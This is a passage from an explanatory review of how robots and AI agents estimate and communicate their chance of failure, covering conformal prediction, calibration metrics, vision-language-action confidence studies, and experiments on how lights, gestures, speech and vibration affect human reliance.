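Israelsen and colleagues illustrate the factors with a delivery vehicle that must evade a pursuer on the way to its destination. If the vehicle has interpreted its instructions perfectly but has never made the trip, user intent should score high and past experience low. If it has done badly on the same roads, and its supervisor's revised wishes are hard to translate into rewards, both factors should score low.

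Reporting the factors separately could help an owner choose what to do. The owner can give a clearer instruction if alignment with user intent is low, or carry the glasses by hand if the robot has a bad record with glassware. The framework also allows a single combined score, but that would not show the owner which factor was the problem.

So far, Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed calculations only for expected outcome and solver quality, and both use the robot's model of the world without checking it. A robot whose model has the wrong friction for wet glass could find an excellent plan, simulate it successfully, report high values for both factors, and then drop the glass. Model validity should reflect this error, but it is one of the three factors without a detailed calculation.

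### A robot that asks for help

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns confidence scores of unknown quality into a set of answers that includes the correct one with a chosen frequency. In 2023, Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. The language models they used are now far out of date, but the method does not depend on those models.

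Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a confidence, say 0.55 for the plastic bowl, 0.30 for the metal bowl and very little for the rest.
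3. Engineers have already collected 400 example scenarios and marked the correct action in each. For every example, they subtract the model's confidence in the correct action from 1, so a high number means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
4. They sort these 400 numbers. For a target of 85 per cent they take the 341st smallest, because 85 per cent of 401 is 340.85. Suppose it is 0.8.
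5. The robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. Both bowls remain, so it asks which one the person means. If only one option remained, it would act without asking.

The calculation uses 401 because it counts the new scenario along with the 400 examples. If all 401 come from the same source, the new scenario's number is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It therefore falls among the lowest 341 at least 85 per cent of the time, and when it does, the set includes the correct action.

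This 85 per cent is an average over possible batches of examples, so the rate for a particular batch may be lower. Ren and colleagues therefore use a slightly stricter threshold. This guarantees, with 99 per cent probability over the choice of examples, that the robot and its helper will together complete at least the target share of new scenarios from the same distribution. For tasks with several steps, they apply the method to the lowest confidence in the sequence, so the guarantee covers the complete plan.

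The guarantee assumes that the helper always picks the correct action when the robot offers it, that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly, and that the robot can carry out whatever action it selects. The guarantee is also an average over scenarios, so a robot that handles bowls almost perfectly could meet an 85 per cent target while getting most of its rarer requests wrong.

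In a test in an office kitchen, a mobile robot arrived at a correct plan 87 per cent of the time, above the 85 per cent target, but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. The guarantee covered the plans but not the physical work, so it would not help predict whether a wet glass will slip.

Meeting the target also took a lot of human help. The kitchen robot asked for help in 67 per cent of cases. In a separate food-sorting test with a target of 75 per cent, the robot completed 74 per cent of the trials but asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of them. Without help, it completed 38 per cent.

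The guarantee holds even if the language model's confidence estimates are poor, because the robot compensates by asking for help more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options labelled D and E, the plans still met the target, but the share of cases that needed help rose to 86 per cent. If a model's confidence bore no relation to the right answer, the robot could still meet the target by asking for help in nearly every case.

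### Three scores for reported confidence

Estimates can be too high or too low on average, or they can fail to separate the attempts that will succeed from those that won't. Three scores are in common use. Each uses a record of N tasks, with the robot's reported confidence c and the outcome y (1 for success, 0 for failure) for each task.

**Calibration error** measures the gap between reported confidence and the actual success rate. Sort the tasks into groups with similar confidence. If group b has n_b tasks, an average confidence of c_b and a success rate of s_b, then:

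calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |s_b − c_b|

A robot has a calibration error of zero if its success rate matches the chance of success it reports, at every level. For example, it succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks for which it reports an 80 per cent chance of success.

**Discrimination** measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. Pair every success with every failure. If there are S successes and F failures, the success had the higher confidence in W pairs, and the two tied in T pairs, then:

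discrimination = (W + ½T) ÷ (S × F)

A value of 1 means every success had a higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 means the confidence separates them no better than chance. This value equals the area under the ROC curve. For every possible alarm threshold, the curve plots the share of failures that would set off an alarm against the share of successes that would also set one off.

**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

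Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (c − y)²

Two hypothetical robots each attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 90. Robot A reports 90 per cent confidence every time. Robot B reports 97.5 per cent confidence on 80 tasks and succeeds at 78 of them, and reports 60 per cent on the other 20 and succeeds at 12.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 0.83 |
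| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.0675 |

Both robots are perfectly calibrated; for Robot B, 78 is 97.5 per cent of 80 and 12 is 60 per cent of 20. To score discrimination, each robot has 90 × 10 = 900 pairs of one success and one failure, and a tie counts as half. All of Robot A's pairs are ties, so it scores 0.5. For Robot B, the success had the higher confidence in 78 × 8 = 624 pairs, and 78 × 2 + 12 × 8 = 252 pairs were ties, so it scores (624 + 126) ÷ 900, or about 0.83.

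Robot A's Brier score is (90 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9²) ÷ 100 = 0.09. Robot B's is (78 × 0.025² + 2 × 0.975² + 12 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6²) ÷ 100 = 0.0675.

Only Robot B's confidence estimates help its user decide which tasks to watch. Someone who watches its 20 low-confidence tasks will see eight of the ten failures, while someone who watches 20 of Robot A's tasks can expect to see two. In the kitchen where carrying an object takes one minute and dealing with a drop takes twenty, Robot A's owner spends 200 minutes per hundred objects dealing with drops, twice as long as carrying everything by hand. Robot B's owner can carry the 20 low-confidence objects and deal with two drops among the rest, which takes 60 minutes. Robot B therefore saves 40 minutes compared with carrying everything by hand, while Robot A adds 100, even though both robots have the same success rate and are perfectly calibrated.

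Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration either. A robot that reported 50 per cent before each of its 90 successes and 40 per cent before each of its ten failures would have perfect discrimination and a calibration error of 0.49. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination, because anyone with a record of past results can work out the actual success rate for each report. This correction cannot help Robot A, because its reports are all the same.

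The Brier score reflects both qualities, but it also depends on how often the robot succeeds. If Robot A improved until it succeeded 99 per cent of the time and always reported 99 per cent, its Brier score would fall to 0.0099, far better than Robot B's, even though its estimates still wouldn't show which tasks it was more likely to fail. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare between robots with different success rates.

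Measured calibration error depends partly on the number of trials. If a perfectly calibrated robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time and each group contains about 40 tasks, chance alone will produce a gap between predicted and observed success rates of nearly four percentage points on average.

### Confidence in vision-language-action models

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured the calibration of four of these models on simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. They ran 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model version and task group. The models choose movements from a fixed list of tokens, much as a language model chooses words, and assign each token a probability. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the robot's first movement and treated this average as the robot's confidence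 that it would complete the whole task.

Calibration error ranged from 0.05 to 0.38. The highest error came from the model OpenVLA on a set of longer tasks, where it succeeded in only 53 per cent of trials. Frequent success did not ensure good calibration. UniVLA succeeded in 97 per cent of trials on one group of tasks but had a calibration error of 0.16. Its confidence must have been too low, since a 97 per cent success rate leaves almost no room for overconfidence.

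The published results also allow a comparison with Robot A. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 82.8 per cent of trials and had a Brier score of 0.150. Reporting 82.8 per cent every time would have scored 0.142, which is slightly better. By the same calculation, always reporting the success rate would have beaten the model's own confidence in all 22 combinations. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knows the exact success rate before the trials. The token probabilities might also become more useful after recalibration.

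Zollo and Zemel tried one remedy that needs no new training. They had another language model reword each instruction in 20 ways, then averaged the robot's confidence across the rewordings. In the OpenVLA example, calibration error fell by 40 per cent, from 0.088 to 0.053, but the Brier score improved only from 0.150 to 0.145. Averaging brought confidence closer to the success rate but added little information about which trials would fail.

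In the models tracked through time, the calibration of their confidence improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. The late decline shows a weakness in using token probabilities, which measure how strongly the model favours its next movement. After a bottle has fallen over, the next movement may still have a high probability even though the task has already failed.

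In one trial, a robot knocked over a wine bottle it was supposed to put on a rack. Its confidence had dropped sharply between 20 and 40 per cent of the way through the trial, before it touched the bottle. A rule that stopped the robot when its confidence was low and an object was close could have prevented this, but would also have interrupted some successful trials. All the trials took place in simulation, mostly on tasks similar to the models' training data.

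*SAFE* compares the discrimination of estimates from several sources, also in simulation. The table shows average scores, multiplied by 100 so that chance is 50, for tasks used to train the detector and for tasks that were not.

| Source of the estimate | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (best of four measures) | 56 | 62 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled movements | 71 | 71 |
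| Distance from past successes and failures (best measure) | 81 | 74 |
| Learned detector (simpler of two versions) | 81 | 78 |

Token probabilities predicted failure only slightly better than chance, which suggests that recalibration would not have made them useful. Their averages cover two of the four test settings because the models in the other two don't use tokens. Comparing features with those from past attempts worked as well as the learned detector on familiar tasks, but its performance dropped more on new ones.

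*SAFE* also uses a form of conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. If new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, the threshold limits how many successful attempts will set off a false alarm. It does not limit how many failures are missed, so a detector that never raised an alarm would still meet the false-alarm limit.

### Alarms that come in time

The discrimination scores in *SAFE* also don't show whether an alarm would come in time to serve as a warning. They use the highest failure score from any point in an attempt, so an alarm counts even if it comes after the failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count an alarm as early only if it comes no later than the failure. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed attempt before anything went wrong,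 because they reasoned that it would learn from later recordings what failure looks like after it has happened. They also recorded 3,180 attempts and used Google's Gemini model to mark when each failure occurred in the videos.

The main score is the share of failures that the detector catches early, averaged over false-alarm rates from zero to 40 per cent. A random alarm would score about 20 at most. On a benchmark with more than 200 simulated tasks, VLA-TuG scored about 67 on familiar tasks and between 39 and 47 on new ones, depending on how different the new tasks were. On a real robot it scored 48 on familiar tasks and 26 on new ones, which is hardly better than random. The 26 was still the best score among the methods tested on new real-robot tasks, narrowly ahead of a detector from *SAFE*.

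Podolinsky and colleagues also set limits on false alarms and missed failures together. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run for which the method could find a suitable threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 per cent of those runs and the early-detection limit in 57 to 90 per cent, depending on how strict the limits were.

In four to seven of the 14 runs, the method found no threshold that satisfied both limits, so these percentages come from only seven to ten runs and leave out the hardest cases. Finding no threshold is still a useful result, because the maker learns before the robot goes on sale that the detector isn't good enough.

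With both limits and an estimate of how often the robot fails, one can calculate the minimum share of alarms that will be genuine. In these tests, that minimum was between 58 and 71 per cent, and it would be lower for a robot that failed less often.

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or a bad placement, which could help a user respond differently to each. But on new real-robot tasks, its first guess was only 8 per cent more accurate than always naming the most common type.

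### Confidence in software agents

The same scores apply to AI agents that work only in software. Rabanser and colleagues, who include predictability in their definition of reliability, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks that other researchers had checked for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its own confidence after finishing.

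Recent models were clearly better calibrated on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not noticeably improve and was worse in some of the newest models. On GAIA, recent agents have therefore become more like Robot A. Their confidence is closer to their success rate, but it is no more useful for identifying the tasks they got wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability. Because this score improves when an agent simply succeeds more often, a rise in their predictability rating does not prove that anyone can foresee the agent's failures more easily. Their separate results for calibration and discrimination are more informative. (The formula they print for discrimination leaves out ties, which would give Robot A zero instead of 0.5, although they describe it as equivalent to the area under the ROC curve.)

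Agents' calibration looked much worse on the full set of τ-bench tasks than on the set without the 24 tasks that had errors. The benchmark had wrongly marked some correct answers as failures, so agents lost marks for being confident in them. Robot tests have the same problem whenever an observer mislabels an attempt, as many people did when the robot arm threw away the thermos.

These results may not carry over to robots, since a software agent has no gripper that can slip and can often reread a complete record of what it did. They are also limited because the agents reported their confidence after acting. If an agent reports low confidence after issuing a refund, someone can still check the payment, but it is too late to decide whether to let the agent handle the request.

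## How the estimate is shown: words, numbers, displays, gestures and touch

Robot B's confidence estimates can save its owner time only if the owner learns which objects are risky before the robot picks them up. An uncertainty signal is anything a robot shows, says or does that tells a person how likely the robot is to fail.

### What a designer has to choose

A designer has to decide what the signal conveys and which channel carries it, such as speech, a number, a graphic, a light, a gesture, a pause or a vibration. A robot about to lift a wet wine glass could indicate how likely it is to drop it, where the problem is (the stem), why (the glass is wet) or what help it needs (someone to carry it). A light can easily show that a drop is likely, but the robot would have to use language to explain that the glass is wet.

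The number of levels a display needs depends on what the user can do in response. If the user can only carry an object or leave it to the robot, a light that is on or off is enough, provided it comes on at the right probability of a drop. If dealing with a drop takes twenty times as long as carrying the object, that probability is 5 per cent; if it takes six times as long, it is about 17 per cent. A robot with an on-off light therefore needs an estimate of how much trouble each drop would cause, but if it shows the probability instead, the user can make that judgement.

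Signals also differ in timing. A continuous signal competes for attention with everything else in the kitchen. A signal that appears only above a set level of risk is less distracting, but when it is absent, the owner can't tell whether the robot is confident or the signal is broken. A robot that reports its confidence only when asked doesn't warn its owner about failures the owner didn't suspect.

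### Words and numbers

A robot could say "I'll probably manage this one", but people disagree about what such phrases mean. In 1951, a group of American intelligence analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the group's leaders, asked what odds each had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Bartneck and Moltchanova (2020) studied phrases such as "likely" and "almost certainly" for use by robots and found that they corresponded to numerical probabilities systematically but imperfectly, as Bector, Yeoh and colleagues note in *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026). Phrases may therefore be good enough to show that one glass is riskier than another, but they are a poor guide to whether a risk is worth taking. If dealing with a drop takes six minutes, an owner who thinks "probably" means a 75 per cent chance of success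 should carry the glass themselves, while one who thinks it means 90 per cent should leave it to the robot.

A number such as "80 per cent" leaves less room for disagreement than a word such as "probably", and users can check it against the robot's record. However, a number can look more precise than the estimate behind it. If a robot can't distinguish a 70 per cent chance of success from an 80 per cent one, it would be better to use a few fixed phrases and show the range each one covers.

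### A graphic or a pause

In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) compared a graphic with a robot's own behaviour as ways to show the robot's confidence. They told 36 participants that a mishap at a factory might have left some pills defective. A robot arm picked up a box of pills, signalled its confidence that the box was sound, and put it in a package. The participant then added a box known to be safe and decided whether to ship the package or send it for more testing.

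For half the participants, a phone on the arm displayed 100 small pictures of pill boxes, and the share in white matched the robot's confidence. The other half had to judge from the arm's movements. When its confidence was lower, the arm hovered longer over the box and then carried it more slowly. If c is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the published timings follow two formulas:

waiting time = 6 × (1 − c) seconds

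travel time = 5 + 5 × (1 − c) seconds

| Confidence | Waiting time | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 s | 9.0 s |
| 60% | 2.4 s | 7.0 s |
| 90% | 0.6 s | 5.5 s |
| 95% | 0.3 s | 5.25 s |
| 99% | 0.06 s | 5.05 s |

This mapping makes low confidence obvious but barely distinguishes the higher levels. A robot with 90 per cent confidence is ten times as likely to fail as one with 99 per cent, yet the arm takes only about a second longer. At 95 per cent, the point where an owner facing twenty-minute clean-ups should step in, the arm would pause for only a third of a second. A designer could use most of the available waiting time to distinguish confidence levels between 80 and 100 per cent.

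A preliminary test shows the same weakness. Sixty online raters watched videos and classified the robot's confidence as low, high or 100 per cent. Those who saw the pictures of pill boxes were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who saw the arm wait and slow down. The arm group recognised low confidence at least 90 per cent of the time, but high and full confidence only 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

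In the main experiment, each participant packed ten boxes in each of three sessions. The robot's confidence was mostly between 15 and 25 per cent in one session, mostly above 90 per cent in another, and always 100 per cent in the third. Participants who judged from the arm's movements shipped an average of 7.0 packages out of ten, compared with 4.7 for those who saw the graphic. In the 100 per cent session, 12 of the 18 people in the movement group shipped every package, as did seven of the 18 in the graphic group. Six people in the graphic group changed their minds about a package during that session, and nobody in the movement group did.

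Participants' comments suggest a reason for the difference. Many people in the graphic group set themselves a confidence threshold, typically between 90 and 95 per cent, and several distrusted a robot that was always 100 per cent confident. People in the movement group tended to describe the robot as either confident or not. Schömbs and colleagues conclude that movement is intuitive but loses information, while a graphic supports more careful decisions but may cause distrust.

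It is harder to say which group decided better. Participants could not check whether the robot was right, and the researchers counted shipping as correct only when the robot's confidence was 100 per cent. By that rule, being more willing to ship was right in one session and wrong in the other two. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers also asked participants to estimate the robot's average confidence, but the question as printed uses the word "uncertainty" instead. After the full-confidence session, anyone who took this literally would have answered zero, which may be why the graphic group's average answer was only 76 per cent.

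### Hesitation and body language

A robot can also show hesitation by moving slowly. *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013) describes a robot that turns slowly towards a person before giving advice it has low confidence in. The delay comes before the advice, so the listener can be sceptical from the start.

Bector and colleagues studied which movements make a robot arm look hesitant. They showed 55 people four animations of an arm approaching an object and asked what state each one expressed. The hesitant version approached slowly, paused five times and backed away three times, by five centimetres each time. Thirty-four people called it hesitant and 14 called it fearful. Another version, which looked at the object from different angles as it approached, was meant to look curious. Twenty-nine people called it curious, but 13 called it hesitant.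 In a kitchen, that mistake could lead someone to help a robot that is getting a better look at a glass and may not need help.

These figures probably overstate how clear the movements were. Participants saw all four animations together, with all four intended answers among the options, so they could work out some answers by elimination.

The researchers then changed one feature of the movement at a time. Of the 55 participants, 54 thought the arm looked more hesitant when it retreated five times than when it retreated once. Most also thought that longer pauses and a slower approach looked more hesitant. A robot could therefore show several levels of uncertainty by varying how often it backs away. But more retreats and longer pauses also made the fearful arm look more fearful, so they don't help people tell hesitation from fear. Designers set all these movements by hand, and there is not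 yet a method for calculating them from a robot's actual uncertainty.

The meaning of a pause also depends on the situation. Other researchers have programmed robots to yield by hesitating when a person reaches for the same object. A robot that stops above a wine glass might have low confidence, be letting its owner go first, or have frozen like the puzzle robot that stopped for 15 seconds.

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared body language directly with other channels. They showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next. The study covered where the robot would move, not whether it would fail. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

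| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body language, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| Written phrase | 88% |

People's predictions were about three times as accurate with body language as with no signal, but people were slightly less confident in them. Predictions were no more accurate with several agreeing signals than with speech or text alone. Language had an advantage because phrases such as "TURNING LEFT" gave participants the answer. It would probably also work well for warnings of failure, since "I may drop this glass" is just as direct. But the study doesn't show how well people would distinguish a small risk from a large one.

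### Lights and speech

In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for a wheeled robot to communicate, either through a strip of coloured lights or through a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which spoke, pointed and turned its head. They showed videos to 97 people online and demonstrated the real robot to 139 visitors at a museum in Munich.

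Across both settings, 77 per cent of people recognised a pulsing red light as an error signal, and 91 per cent recognised the humanoid's error signal. The gap was much larger when the robot was about to turn. The moving yellow light was understood by 33 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the humanoid. The researchers conclude that lights are "equally effective" for errors, which is inconsistent with their own figures. Still, 77 per cent is a good result for an inexpensive signal that also works in a noisy room.

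The robot showed the same red light when it had a fault as when something was blocking its way. The humanoid could say the way was blocked and ask someone to clear it. Red also conventionally means that something has already gone wrong, so if a robot used it before a risky grasp, its owner might think it had already failed.

The average score for understanding the messages fell from 65 per cent online to 35 per cent at the museum, with a larger drop for lights than for the humanoid. The studies of pill boxes, arm movements and Spot all used videos for at least some of their comparisons, so their recognition rates may also be higher than they would be in a busy room.

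### Touch

Vibration can reach people whose eyes are busy. For the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Feeling Uncertain*, Driessen (2019) worked with researchers at the Honda Research Institute to test a vibrating belt on fourteen people in a driving simulator. When another vehicle was less than nine seconds from a collision, the belt vibrated on the side of the waist facing that vehicle's lane, and the vibration grew stronger as the time shortened.

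In a tunnel, the simulated sensors could identify another vehicle's lane only within 33 metres. Beyond that, they could detect that something was ahead or behind, but not in which lane. The belt showed this uncertainty about location by sweeping the vibration back and forth across the directions of both lanes once a second. The strength of the vibration still represented urgency.

Fog also limited the drivers' own view to 33 metres, about one second of travel at 120 kilometres an hour. Driessen measured how close they came to hitting slow cars ahead, using the shortest time to collision in each encounter. This time averaged 1.24 seconds when the belt gave no signal until the sensors had identified the lane, 2.59 seconds with the sweeping signal, and 3.90 seconds when the sensors could always identify the lane.

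Much of the benefit probably came from the earlier warning. A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour takes nine seconds to close a 100-metre gap on one doing 80, but only three to close a 33-metre gap. The sweeping signal therefore gave drivers about six extra seconds. The experiment shows that an early, vague warning can be better than waiting for certainty. It did not include an equally early buzz with no direction, so it can't show how much the sweep itself helped.

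In fog, drivers rated the belt's sweeping signal almost as useful as the precise one, at 1.37 and 1.41 on a scale from −2 to 2. In rain that did not block their view, the rating fell to 0.16. The signal drew their eyes to the mirrors in fog when a vehicle was coming from behind. One participant found the sweep very intuitive, while another could not tell whether the belt was signaling uncertainty or was hard to interpret. Designers risk this confusion whenever they convey uncertainty by making a signal less specific instead of stating the uncertainty directly.

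*Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022) describes an inflatable sleeve around a robot arm whose pressure rises from 1 to 3 pounds per square inch in proportion to the robot's uncertainty. Someone guiding the arm by hand can feel where the robot is uncertain without looking away.

### When the user has the missing information

Sometimes a robot is likely to fail because it lacks information that its owner has. If it can't find the wine glasses, for example, asking where they are is more useful than warning that it may fail. The robot then needs a way to use an uncertain answer, such as "probably in the dishwasher, but maybe on the terrace".

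Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025), in *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication*, studied ways for users to express uncertainty to a robot. The robot did not express any uncertainty of its own. Twenty-eight people marked on a map where an umbrella and a bag might be, using three methods: setting a probability for each place with a slider, painting likely areas on a heat map, and ranking places from most to least likely.

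Ranking took an average of 109 seconds, compared with 141 for painting and 152 for the sliders. People also found ranking easier to use than the sliders, and it reproduced the correct order of places about as well. Painting reproduced that order least accurately. The researchers then simulated a robot searching with each set of answers. The average search took 40 steps with rankings, 32 with sliders and 31 with painted maps, but no difference between any two methods was statistically significant.

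Participants could check the likelihood of each location while they worked, so they did not have to estimate probabilities. Real owners would have to rely on memory, which might make the sliders even harder to use. A robot could also show its own guesses on the map and let the owner correct them, but Porfirio and colleagues did not test this.

### Familiar gestures and false impressions

Most people understand the gesture when a robot scratches its head before a difficult grasp, but in people the gesture usually comes with other abilities. Someone who hesitates over a wet glass knows that glass breaks and would probably notice a child's hand in the way. A robot may make the same gesture whenever a number falls below a threshold, without knowing that glass breaks or being able to notice the hand.

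Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, argue that when a robot has one skill, people tend to assume it also has the skills that usually accompany that one in humans. But a robot that asks "How are you?" may not understand speech at all, and one that can tutor a child may not recognise that the child is choking. With uncertainty signals, such a false impression could be most dangerous when the robot does not hesitate. An owner who thinks the robot notices danger as a person would may take a smooth reach as evidence that the way is clear.

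Telling users about the robot's limits may not be enough. Malle and colleagues point out that people ignore manuals, and that some reactions to humanlike features persist even when people know they are mistaken. They also worry that a robot that can explain itself would seem so sophisticated that people would credit it with even more abilities. They recommend "restrained design", which avoids appearance, speech and behaviour that lead people to expect more than the robot can do. They draw on research about social robots in general and do not test uncertainty signals.

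The main argument for humanlike cues is that people already know how to read them. This matters most for visitors and passers-by, who won't learn a code of lights or vibrations. Most participants in the pill experiment recognised the arm's pause as hesitation, although their preview had shown them only how it moved at full confidence. But familiar cues are not always clear. A quarter of the people who watched the hesitant animated arm thought it was afraid. Learning such a code is also a small burden for someone who uses a robot every day. A plain pause by an arm with no face seems a reasonable compromise, because people can recognise it and it suggests fewer other abilities than head-scratching does.

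### Matching the channel to the situation

An owner deciding in advance what to carry has time to read, so a number or graphic for each object is the best choice, especially when some failures are worse than others. For someone working beside the robot, a light or a clear pause that marks only the risky attempts works better. Vibration suits people who need to look elsewhere, and it shows direction particularly well. When the robot needs help, speech or text can explain what to do, and a light can draw attention to the message in a noisy place.

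These recommendations rest on indirect evidence. None of these experiments reported the same estimates of a robot's chance of failing at its own physical task through several channels and then measured whether people stepped in at the right moments. Schömbs and colleagues came closest, but their robot expressed confidence about the pills, not its grip. Cohen and colleagues compared more channels, but only for intended movement. The experiments were also short, so they can't show whether an owner would still notice a half-second pause after living with the robot for a month.

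## How uncertainty signals change what people leave to the robot

A user who gets a warning has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose checking an attempt takes 1 unit of time or money and always catches a failure, while an unchecked failure loses the user 10 units. If the chance of failure is p, leaving the attempt unchecked loses 10p units on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile when 10p is more than 1, which means when p is above 10 per cent.

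Robots A and B both succeed at 90 tasks in 100. Robot A reports 90 per cent confidence every time, which is exactly the threshold for checking. The total cost is 100 units whether the user checks all 100 tasks or checks none and accepts the ten failures. Robot B reports low confidence on 20 tasks, which include eight of its ten failures. If the user checks only those 20, the checks cost 20 units and the two remaining failures cost another 20, for a total of 40.

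The saving also depends on what failures and checks cost. Robot B fails at 40 per cent of its doubtful tasks and 2.5 per cent of the rest. If a failure costs less than 2.5 times as much as a check, even the doubtful tasks aren't worth checking. If it costs more than 40 times as much, the user should check everything. Robot B's signal changes what a sensible user does only between those limits, so outside them it saves nothing, even if it is perfectly accurate.

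### Gestures that come before a failure

In *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues (2016) tested whether people learn to use a robot's gestures as warnings. In their first study, the robot's gestures predicted its errors for some participants but not for others, while the error rate stayed the same.

Participants who saw predictive gestures forecast the robot's performance better. They also rated the robot as more trustworthy, understandable and reliable. Most research on robot faults doesn't compare robots that fail equally often but differ in how well people can predict when they will fail. This study comes close to making that comparison.

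Participants who gave one robot a higher reliability rating than another were wrong if they took reliability to mean the success rate, but right if they took it to mean how far they could depend on the robot, because a failure they can see coming does less damage. A rating scale cannot show which meaning they used, or which additional tasks they would leave to the robot. A user of Robot B has good reason to leave it more of the 80 tasks for which it signals confidence, but a higher opinion of the robot overall might also lead that user to leave it the uncertain ones.

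In the second study, participants took more preventive action after a gesture when they had learned that such gestures came before errors. This behaviour is stronger evidence than the ratings, since the people who understood the signal stepped in when it mattered. But the researchers had arranged for the gestures to match the errors. A robot relying on its own estimate would sometimes gesture before a success and stay still before a failure.

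People could also mistake coincidence for a link between gestures and errors. If a robot fails at ten tasks in 100 and gestures before ten tasks picked at random, the chance that at least one gesture comes just before a failure is 67 per cent. Someone who remembers that one occasion and forgets the other gestures will wrongly believe that the gesture is a warning. They will then check the robot at the wrong moments, and may feel safe the rest of the time. Makers who add gestures to a robot for charm should expect some owners to treat them as predictions of how it will perform.

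### Taking over the controls

The operator of a mobile robot can often switch between driving it and letting it drive itself, so their choice of mode shows over time how much they rely on the robot. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) used this to test how operators respond when a robot displays its confidence while its reliability rises and falls. They found that the display changed how operators divided control with the robot, independently of how much they trusted it.

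*Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by Yanco, one of the researchers, gives more detail. Operators had to follow the correct path, avoid hitting objects, finish quickly and do secondary tasks, and their pay depended on how well they did. Twelve operators worked without confidence feedback. The other 16 worked with it, in two groups of eight that saw different forms of the display. Feedback did not change operators' trust. It improved their strategy for choosing a mode, but they also switched modes more often and had a higher workload.

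Anyone who had measured only trust would have concluded that the display had no effect. Reliance can change even when trust does not, because an operator may keep the same general opinion of a robot and still take control when it reports trouble.

However, the operators without feedback averaged 37 years old, while those with feedback averaged 22. Younger operators might switch modes more readily whatever the screen displays, so age may explain some of the difference in behavior. Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing, which would reduce the workload.

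*Robot Health Indicator* (2023) describes a similar trade-off. Operators saw a "health bar" showing how far the robot's performance had degraded, with any value below 0.7 counted as unhealthy. The bar made no significant difference to the share of time they drove manually overall, but with it they kept manual control of an unhealthy robot for longer. Although most preferred having the bar, operators did worse on a secondary task when they had it, which suggests that using it took perceptual effort. Three participants thought its colours sometimes didn't match the robot's state.

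A good uncertainty signal should often shift people's help to where the robot needs it without changing the total amount. A study that measured only minutes of manual driving would miss this benefit.

Conlon and colleagues tested reports given before the task began, using a simulated vehicle that crossed a grid of debris and craters. Their 155 online participants could drive the vehicle, let it drive itself, or abort. The map was dark beyond the range of the vehicle's sensors, so participants could not look ahead for craters. Some received the vehicle's real self-assessment, which was one of five phrases from "very bad" to "very good", and others received one of those phrases picked at random. Everyone also did some tasks with no report. For some participants the vehicle drove well, and for others about half its moves were random.

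Participants had significantly fewer failures with real self-assessments than with no report. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and report its size as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their printed test statistic gives about 0.15, which is nearer to small. Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a report, so some of the drop in failures may come from people giving up on hard tasks rather than getting more vehicles to the goal. Giving up could still be sensible, since participants lost three bonus points for an abort and five for a failure.

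To measure reliance, the researchers counted moves:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) ÷ (robot's moves + participant's moves)

A value of +1 means the robot did all the driving and −1 means the participant did. People drove significantly more after "bad" and "very bad" reports than after "good" and "very good" ones. Reported trust was only slightly higher with real reports than with none, and the difference was not statistically significant. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports that self-assessment increased trust in an online navigation study, but that may be the same experiment, so it would be unwise to count it as a second confirmation.

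Some participants kept using automatic control after a poor report, and Conlon and colleagues suggest that future work should look for a bias towards automation. The bonus scheme offers a simpler explanation. Participants lost a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand and five points for a failure. Driving the full width of the grid by hand took 30 moves, or three points, so it was worthwhile only if it cut the chance of failure by at least 60 percentage points. A participant who took over near the craters and let the vehicle drive the rest of the way was following the incentives, even after a "very bad" report.

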